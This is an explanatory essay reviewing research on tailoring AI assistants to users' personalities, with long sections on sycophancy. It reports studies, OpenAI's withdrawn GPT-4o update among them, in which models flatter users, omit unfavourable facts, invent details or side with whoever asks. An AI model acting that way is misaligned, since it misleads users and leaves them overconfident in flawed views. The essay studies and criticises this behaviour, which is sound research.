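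It isn't clear that the cue-based assistant succeeded by tailoring its behaviour. The judging models separately rated how well the assistant had adapted to the customer's trait. For introverted, emotionally stable and less open customers, the instruction to use cues changed this rating by 0.09, 0.00 and −0.11 points on a five-point scale. Yet the judges preferred the cue-based assistant for all three groups, by 20 to 30 percentage points. The instruction may simply have made the assistant more attentive, which everyone likes. Researchers could check this by telling an assistant to be attentive without mentioning personality, or by giving it another customer's personality label.

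No real customer rated anything in this study. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues asked people to compare 175 of the pairs, but these people were also guessing what someone else would like. They agreed with the judging models in 59% of ratings, more often than with each other (47%). As in the simulations by Cohen and colleagues, the customers' exaggerated personalities probably make the results stronger than they would be with ordinary users.

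The Amazon study has real users, though only 14, all professional developers. Each used the cautious, bold and uninstructed versions of the coding assistant to tidy up code. Average ratings of trust, helpfulness and appropriateness didn't differ significantly between versions. Seven developers preferred the bold version, three preferred the cautious version, and one preferred the uninstructed version. Another had no clear preference, and two disliked all three. Four people found the bold version's confidence reckless, and three found the cautious version's checks excessive.

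Garg and colleagues conclude that no single model personality suits everyone, and they recommend letting users customise it. That may be good advice, but the study doesn't support choosing a version to fit the user's personality, because it reports no measure of the developers' traits. We also can't tell how stable their preferences were, because no developer tried a version twice. If the 11 developers with a favourite had picked at random, one version would have got at least seven of their votes about 12% of the time.

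Some products already let users choose how the assistant behaves. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic let users write down preferences, which the software includes with their prompts. In November 2025, OpenAI also added Professional, Candid and Quirky to ChatGPT's menu of preset styles. These names describe how the assistant behaves, so a user can pick one without knowing or revealing anything about their own personality.

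In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders, then rated whether they noticed a change, whether it matched their settings and how helpful the chatbot was. Researchers could use this method to compare how satisfied people are with the settings they choose and with the settings predicted from their answers to a personality questionnaire.

Letting users choose a style can in principle satisfy them more than fitting it to their traits, because their preferences also differ in ways that traits don't predict. Suppose users' preferences between two styles have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and a trait explains a quarter of the variance, which makes γ 0.2. If the styles are equally good on average, fitting them by trait gains 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 points, while giving every user the style they prefer gains 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16 points.

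People may not know which style they prefer until they have tried both, but a developer could learn it from their ratings. Suppose the rating of one conversation varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between two ratings then has a chance variance of 2 × 0.8², or 1.28. After n conversations in each style, a user's average difference explains this share of the variation in preferences:

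0.4² / (0.4² + 1.28/n).

Ratings would explain a quarter of the variation in people's preferences, the same as the trait, after about 2.7 conversations in each style. Three conversations in each style would therefore be as informative as a perfect personality test. If the trait explained more of the variation, ratings from more conversations would be needed to match it, and developers could combine the two.

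Traits have one advantage: users can complete a questionnaire before the first conversation. However, they can also choose from a menu of styles beforehand, which takes seconds instead of minutes. Feedback does not guarantee large gains. In PRISM-X, learning from each participant's own ratings added only 1.5 points out of 100.

### What users could lose

In the study by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, adapting to the customer made booking assistants less truthful. The judging models rated truthfulness on a five-point scale, giving the assistant without personality information an average of 4.71, the cue-based assistant 4.61 and the labelled assistant 4.54. They marked an assistant down for claims that neither the booking database nor the conversation supported, such as an invented detail about a restaurant.

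For two traits, the losses were much larger than these averages. With a label, truthfulness fell from 4.52 to 3.93 for extraverts and from 4.56 to 3.95 for people high in openness. The label also seemed to raise satisfaction most for these customers. A chatty, imaginative description of a restaurant may please them partly because it goes beyond the facts, and they might be less satisfied once they visit.

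The cue-based assistant scored slightly higher on meeting customers' requirements, at 4.53 against 4.41. Labels raised the share of successful restaurant bookings from 78% to 83% but lowered the share for hotel bookings from 92% to 89%.

Style preferences can also affect answers to factual questions. Okite and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a user's stated preference, such as a liking for concise answers or practical examples. They calculated a breakage rate, the share of questions a model answered correctly without the preference but incorrectly with it. It was 5% for GPT-4.1, 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Mistral-7B, a small model. These models are all from 2025 or earlier. Larger models were generally less affected by the preferences.

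The breakage rate overstates the loss of accuracy because it ignores questions that go from wrong to right. Okite and colleagues also measured how much the set of correct answers changed in either direction, and this was above 8% even for GPT-4.1. With a breakage rate of 5%, this means at least three questions became right for every five that became wrong, so GPT-4.1's net loss was less than two questions for every 100 it had originally got right. Some users would still get a wrong answer because of a preference about style.

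The harm depended on the preference and the question. A request for brevity could remove reasoning that a hard question needed. On short questions about common misconceptions, requests for brevity did the least damage, while requests for context or practical examples did more. Adding irrelevant preferences, such as a vegan diet when the question was about computing, mostly made models follow the relevant preference less often rather than give more wrong answers.

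The study tested explicit preferences, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose if it were given a personality label instead. But a developer might well fit a model to introverts by asking it for shorter answers, which carries the same risk. Users may not notice the lost accuracy, just as Ju and Aral's participants may not have realised that their pairings were harmful.

Okite and colleagues had one model answer the question without seeing the user's preference, and a second model rewrite the answer to suit the user. For the larger Llama 3 model, this lowered the share of answers that were either wrong or ignored the preference from 9.0% to 6.5%, and for Mixtral-8x7B from 26.1% to 18.9%. The method works for tone and length, which a model can change after the facts are settled. It is less suited to a task like choosing a restaurant, where the answer itself depends on the user's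 preferences.

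## The risk that a tailored model reinforces the user's views

Learning from a user's ratings may satisfy them better than giving them a personality test, but people tend to give high ratings to a model that agrees with them. A model tuned to one person's satisfaction could therefore become sycophantic, which means that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The feared process has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

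| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users rate agreement highly | Experiments show this on average for opinions and personal advice |
| A system that learns from ratings agrees more | OpenAI reported a case involving many users' feedback; for one user's ratings, this is an inference |
| The user hears fewer objections | Several models found less fault with users after receiving notes about them |
| The user becomes more confident | Single conversations show this in comparison with a model that argues back, but less clearly in comparison with a neutral one |

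No published experiment appears to follow all four steps in the same people.

### Changing the tone, the facts or the conclusion

Suppose a café owner asks whether to open on Sundays, and the model has a note from earlier conversations that she loves the idea. Nearby shops are busy on Sundays, but two of her three employees refuse to work weekends. The best advice is to try it for a month. A model could adapt its answer to her in three ways:

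- **Tone.** It shares her enthusiasm, or gets to the point in two lines if she prefers that. She still learns about the staffing problem, and the advice is still to try it for a month.
- **Facts.** It describes the busy shops and leaves out the employees. Everything it tells her is true and it still recommends a trial, but she will be too optimistic about how the trial will go.
- **Conclusion.** It mentions the employees, then tells her to skip the trial and commit to a year of Sundays.

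A selective answer is hard to notice because it contains no false statement. Suppose a user is 60% sure that a policy works, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Three studies suggest that it works and three suggest that it doesn't, and each result is twice as likely if the side it supports is right. A user who hears about all six should stay 60% sure. If the model mentions only the three favourable studies and the user takes them for a fair sample, the odds rise to 1.5 × 2³ = 12 to 1, or about 92%.

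*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a bias in the data people see. A sycophantic model picks examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were true, instead of examples that are typical of the world. Even a perfectly rational user becomes overconfident if they don't know the examples were chosen this way.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that these adaptations have different effects. In the last of its three experiments, 1,183 people discussed political issues with chatbots that either agreed or disagreed with them. Some of the chatbots presented one-sided facts, while others only validated or disputed what the person said. The one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, but it was the validation that made the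 conversations enjoyable. A developer might therefore be able to leave out the one-sided facts and still keep much of the pleasure of an agreeable chatbot.

In practice, a model's tone is hard to separate from the substance of its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that models instructed to play agreeable characters tended to validate users' opinions more, though the size of the effect varied greatly between models, and some showed no effect or the opposite one. It recommends that a model instructed to be agreeable also be instructed to put accuracy first.

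People who read other users' conversations also associate sycophancy with empathy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people rate chatbots in such conversations and found three components of sycophancy. Readers thought better of chatbots that seemed excited to talk and worse of those that seemed eager to please, while uncritical agreement had mixed associations. It may therefore be safer to adapt a model's excitement than its agreement, but readers may be less charmed by flattery than the person receiving it.

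### How much users reward agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People rated the agreeing version's responses 0.46 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale, and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again.

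These figures probably overstate the appeal of sycophancy over an ordinary good answer, because the study compared the sycophantic model with one that condemned the user whatever they had done. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They found that people often took attempts at neutrality as implicit approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabelled and in random order, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeing AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

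The same result means 45% of people chose an AI that didn't set out to agree with them. If those preferences are stable, a model that learned from each person's choices would become more agreeable for some users and less for others. A single model trained on everyone's votes might give everyone the majority's choice. Personalisation could therefore reduce sycophancy for some users, but the people who most wanted agreement would get more of it.

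There may also be a limit to how much agreement people reward. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and had them discuss three policies with it, including a four-day working week. One version was the ordinary model with no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary model. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model.

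The ordinary model, however, was already quite sycophantic. On a test in which users state a view before asking a question, it agreed with them 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version. When simulated users kept pressing for a wrong answer, the ordinary model's final answer was correct 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version and 8.7% for the more sycophantic version. A developer who followed satisfaction ratings would have no reason to choose the more sycophantic version over the ordinary model, but would have a reason to avoid the accuracy-first version.

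Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. The accuracy-first version also scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model on respect, despite instructions to be respectful. If the problem was how the model disagreed, a developer could fix it by changing only the tone.

### From high ratings to a more agreeable model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it was too sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Results from small trials with users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly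 off.

This is the clearest real case of ratings making a model more agreeable, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so its explanation is a diagnosis rather than an experimental result. The ratings also came from a huge number of users and changed one model for everybody. A model tailored to one person could plausibly learn to agree with that person, since the same incentive applies, but this is an inference.

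Personalisation can increase agreement even if the model learns nothing from ratings. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories from a Reddit forum in which someone asks whether they were in the wrong. In each case, the forum's members had decided that the person was in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

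Each model answered with no information about the student, with the student's past conversations, or with a short profile of the student drawn from those conversations. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic with no information | Change with past conversations | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
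| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A profile contains less information than the conversations it summarises, yet in three models it increased sycophancy much more. One reason may be that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Some of the effect of past conversations also did not depend on information about the user. When Jain and colleagues substituted unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini.

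The published changes may not be averages across all 38 students. The regression has separate terms for men, liberals and how well the model understood the student, so the main coefficient, as written, describes the eight students who were neither men nor liberal. None of the other terms was significant, so there is no sign that the changes differed between groups, but the +45 is less precise than it looks.

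Later tests had similar results. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems, which extract and store facts about a user, with giving the model the old conversations. Across five models, the memory systems produced more sycophancy. Much of the increase came from the extraction step, possibly because a summary keeps the user's opinion but loses the doubts they expressed about it. *PersistBench* (2026) found that models would repeat a false or extreme belief from a user's stored profile even when the user asked a neutral question.

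Both of these tests used artificial conversations or profiles, and the students in the study by Jain and colleagues didn't ask for the advice themselves. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, which is encouraging because it suggests that a model can use information about someone without becoming more sycophantic.

Models can also adapt their perspective without openly agreeing. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain a policy on each of ten political topics, though nobody asked for explanations that suited the students' politics. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own views, from 1 to 4. Past conversations made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But explanations were rated closer to the student's views when the model could describe the student's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing, by about 0.4 points for Claude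 and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

### Whether agreement makes people more certain

Rathje and colleagues found, in three experiments with 3,285 participants, that short conversations with agreeing chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeing ones did the opposite. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the first experiment included a control group whose chatbot talked about cats and dogs. Such a group helps show whether answers would have drifted anyway, and Eder and colleagues' debate experiment lacked one.

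In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on real conflicts, people who talked to the agreeing version thought they were more in the right, by 1.04 points on a 7-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points. In a related experiment with invented conflicts, friendlier wording did not change these judgements, which is further evidence that substance matters more than tone.

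But users can be more confident after talking to an agreeing model than to a condemning one because the agreeing model raises confidence, the condemning one lowers it, or both. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues separates these effects better. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had no AI or had 12 conversations each about personal problems with an agreeing, neutral or challenging one. The topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where agreement could do harm.

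People who used the agreeing AI were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, rather than spiralling upward. They also didn't become less intellectually humble (d = 0.01 compared with the neutral group). In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after a single conversation with the agreeing AI than after one with the neutral AI.

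Naveed and Fain's results fit this pattern. People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first model and 3.6% with the ordinary one (about 20 discussions against 5). Neither the average change in confidence nor how often people changed their opinions differed significantly between the two. The main harm of an agreeable model may therefore be that people miss chances to doubt their views. For someone who is wrong, that can be as bad as active encouragement, but it is different from the model making people steadily more extreme.

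The three-week study doesn't rule out a spiral in a personalised model. Its AI kept no memory between conversations, so it couldn't build on earlier agreement or learn what each person liked to hear. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a theoretical model of such a spiral, in which a user suggests a hunch, the AI confirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version that the AI confirms too. In the theory, even someone who updates their beliefs perfectly rationally can be caught in this spiral. The theory doesn't establish whether this happens to many real people.

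An echo chamber also depends on what users ask. Someone who asks why a policy fails will get reasons for its failure, even from a model that has no information about that person. Sharma, Liao and Xiao introduced the term "generative echo chamber" in 2024, after finding that people searched for political information more selectively when they used a language model. Their study was an early one of AI search, and newer products may present opposing evidence more readily.

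The three-week study did find a social harm. People with the agreeing AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). Friends are an important source of objections, so someone who replaces them with an agreeing AI could hear a narrower range of views. But both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

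### Are some personalities more drawn to agreement?

If agreeable or anxious people especially liked sycophancy, tailoring models to personality would concentrate the risk on them. Researchers have found little sign of this so far. Cheng and colleagues found that none of the traits they tested significantly changed how much better participants rated the agreeing model. Agreeableness did predict participants' ratings overall, a main effect like those found in surveys of attitudes to AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of a model's agreement were no stronger in more agreeable people.

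These tests could have missed a moderate difference. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on real conflicts, the confidence interval implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The standard error for a trait's effect on the preference for agreement is then about 2 × 1.4 / √800, or 0.10 points per standard deviation of the trait. The study therefore had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.28 points, and a lower chance after correction for the number of tests. An earlier 2025 version of the article specifies a ten-statement Big Five questionnaire, and a questionnaire that short would also make the effect look smaller.

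Even if the effect were 0.28 points per standard deviation of the trait, almost everyone would still rate the agreeing model higher than the condemning one. The average preference for agreement was 0.46 points, so it would be 0.74 for someone one standard deviation above the average on the trait and 0.18 for someone one below. The preference would reverse only for people more than 1.6 standard deviations below the average, about 5% of the population.

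Knowing a user's personality didn't make models more sycophantic either. Jain and colleagues had two models describe each student's personality from the student's conversations, and the students rated the descriptions for accuracy. Those ratings had no significant relationship with how often the model took the student's side.

The greater danger may come from giving users models with personalities similar to their own. Agreeable users would then get agreeable models, and participants in Rahman and Desai's trip-planning experiment averaged 4.02 out of 5 on agreeableness. Most people would therefore get a model with the trait that *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* links to validating opinions. Ju and Aral suspected that agreeable agents failed to push back against conscientious users, although their transcripts barely support this.

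### Evidence that a model's influence is small or brief

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. This is good evidence against the idea that a slight slant in everyday conversations will change people's politics.

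The study doesn't test reinforcement, because the chatbot argued against what users already thought. People may resist or ignore arguments against their views and still welcome arguments in favour. Reinforcement would also be hard to see in an average. If a model strengthened everyone's existing opinion, supporters and opponents of a policy would move in opposite directions, and the average might not change. Researchers would need to measure how certain and extreme users' views are, and how willing users are to change their minds when new facts appear.

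A second study found that liking a model did not predict being influenced by it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 people to advise strangers on three dilemmas. Before advising on the second, most participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read fixed text written by AI. Those who had talked to a model then gave personal interests more priority than the control group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points. This difference had almost vanished by the third dilemma.

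Participants' opinions of the model didn't predict how far their priorities shifted, so a sycophantic model that users like might be no more persuasive than a critical one they dislike. The study didn't test this, though, because Rahman and colleagues instructed every model to avoid recommending anything, and none of them took the user's side. Priorities also shifted in a common direction, towards personal interests, rather than towards what each person already believed. And tailoring could reinforce users' views even if people aren't more influenced by models they like, as long as they rate those models highly and keep using them.

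A direct test would give some people a model that learns from their own ratings and others a model that learns from everyone's, then follow both groups for several months. Researchers could ask both models the same questions at intervals and count the relevant objections each one left out. They would also need to measure how certain users were and how often they were right, because growing confidence is not a problem if users' judgement is also improving.

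### Proposed limits

In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) proposed a general framework in which governments would set restrictions that nobody could remove, companies would add their own rules, and users could adapt the model within both. The framework establishes who makes these decisions, but someone still has to specify how far a model may go in agreeing with its user.

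One possible answer is to let a model adapt its tone to the user but not its facts or conclusions, and OpenAI's published rules come close to this. Its 2025 Model Spec tells models to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question. A model may sympathise with the user's reasons for a view, but it shouldn't change its position just to agree. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude also tells the model not to flatter users or try to make them rely on it. These are statements of intent, and developers have to test whether models follow them.

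One test is to describe the same dispute from each side and see whether the model backs whoever is asking. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 pairs of stories. The ordinary model told both parties that they weren't at fault in 24.6% of pairs, compared with 19.4% for the accuracy-first version and 62.7% for the most sycophantic one. To test personalisation, a developer could keep the story fixed and change the user's profile. If irrelevant details in the profile change the verdict, the model is adapting its judgement as well as its tone.

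Jain and colleagues suggest that an interface could show which stored details affected an answer and let users turn personalisation down for some tasks. They also suggest that the software could compare a personalised answer with one generated without any information about the user, and offer another perspective if the personalised answer is much more agreeable. This comparison would add to the cost of each answer. *Recalling Too Well* reports two methods that reduced sycophancy in models with memory while matching existing performance on other tests.

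Letting users choose from a menu of styles won't solve the problem if one of the styles is sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues draw this conclusion from their study, where most participants chose the AI that agreed with them after trying all three. A menu limited to differences in tone, such as brief or chatty, avoids the problem as long as every option gives the same facts and criticism.

### Whether such limits are paternalistic

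Adults choose partisan newspapers and friends who take their side, and a company that refuses to let them choose an agreeable chatbot overrides their judgement about their own lives. It also leaves everyone with the developer's default outlook, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues found tends to be secular. For a religious user, a model that adapts to their values may be less of an echo chamber than the default model, which repeats someone else's values.

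The first reply is that people can't consent to selective evidence if they don't know about it. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased and the ones that disagreed were highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the sycophantic and critical models as objective about equally often. Readers of a partisan newspaper are usually more aware that its coverage is selective.

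This reply supports disclosure more than prohibition. A user who asks for the best case for their own view should be able to get it, because they know the evidence is one-sided and can discount it. In the example of the six studies, the jump from 60% to 92% happens only if the user mistakes the three favourable studies for a fair sample. A limit on undisclosed selection would still allow such requests.

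The objection about a default outlook is stronger, but it applies mostly to values, and a model can adapt to what a person wants from life without hiding facts that affect whether they will get it. For example, if someone puts their religious duties before their career, a model can accept that priority when advising them on a job offer and still tell them that the employer has a poor record of granting time off.

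Values and facts aren't always easy to separate. Every answer leaves out most of what is true, and which facts are relevant depends partly on what the user cares about. A vegetarian choosing a meal doesn't need to hear about the meat dishes. But someone has to decide whether a committed opponent of a policy needs to hear about its benefits, and a rule against selective evidence gives developers some power over that decision. Developers could make this power easier to challenge by publishing their rules and letting outsiders run the two-sided tests.
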